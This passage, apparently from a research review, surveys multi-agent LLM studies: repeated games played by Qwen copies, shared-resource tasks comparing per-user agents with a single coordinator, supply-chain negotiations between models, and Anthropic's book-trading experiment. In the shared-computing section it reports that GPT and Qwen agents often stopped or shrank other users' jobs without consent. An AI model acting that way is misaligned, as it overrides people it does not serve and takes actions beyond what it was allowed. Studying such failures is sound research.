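Kang tested three procedures on copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after that. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched any of the listed equilibria, and how often it matched a particular cooperative pattern.

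| Procedure | Any listed equilibrium | Cooperative pattern | Cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then simulate the future | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

In the first column, mutual defection and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma count as equally successful, so that column does not measure efficiency. For the other columns, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Only the third procedure accounts for the later punishment for defecting.

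Kang describes this as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative strategy once they have favourable beliefs. It is weaker evidence that they would settle on such a strategy unprompted. The successful procedure added a separate step that simulated future play, so the result reflects both the model and the procedure.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

The games so far give each agent a payoff table. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave agents ordinary tasks that drew on a shared resource. They compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, to a single coordinator that served everyone.

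In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible total.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents also did worse than a coordinator in the other three settings. When four programmers needed changes merged before a deadline, teams of separate agents achieved 81% of the best total with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. At a fully booked clinic where patients' information arrived over several calls, teams running GPT-5.6 Sol booked urgent patients and rebooked the patients they displaced in 57% of cases, while the coordinator did so in 93%. With shared bookings and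 food orders, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

These totals alone do not show Pareto inefficiency, because a higher total may leave some users worse off. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and the group's total was usually higher when they did. However, larger teams spent more of the budget on work they never finished, which is closer to pure waste.

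The failures also do not show that the agents were in an inefficient equilibrium. Paliskara and colleagues did not calculate equilibria, and a coordinator has different information from a team as well as different goals. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, without changing what any patient wanted. In the budget game, adding a leader instructed to rank jobs by value raised teams of four and eight above the coordinator. Much of the loss therefore came from agents not acting or not setting priorities. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

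### Negotiation between models

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents had private information, and delay reduced the value of a deal. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before counting losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the gains available with full information.

The parties took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. The delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the available gains, depending on how patient the parties were, so a high rate of agreement does not necessarily mean that bargaining is efficient.

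The division of the gains depended more reliably on which company had made each model than on how capable the model was. The strongest influence was the level of patience specified in an agent's prompt, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. Patience also affects the division in Rubinstein's model, but a user can set the patience in a prompt freely, regardless of the actual losses from delay. Yale has also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or identify the best performer.

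In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books on behalf of Anthropic employees after a short chat with each person about what they liked to read. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. An agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to the agents' limited knowledge of people's preferences, not to how they traded. A deal can be efficient by the agents' own estimates even when two people would still prefer to swap books.
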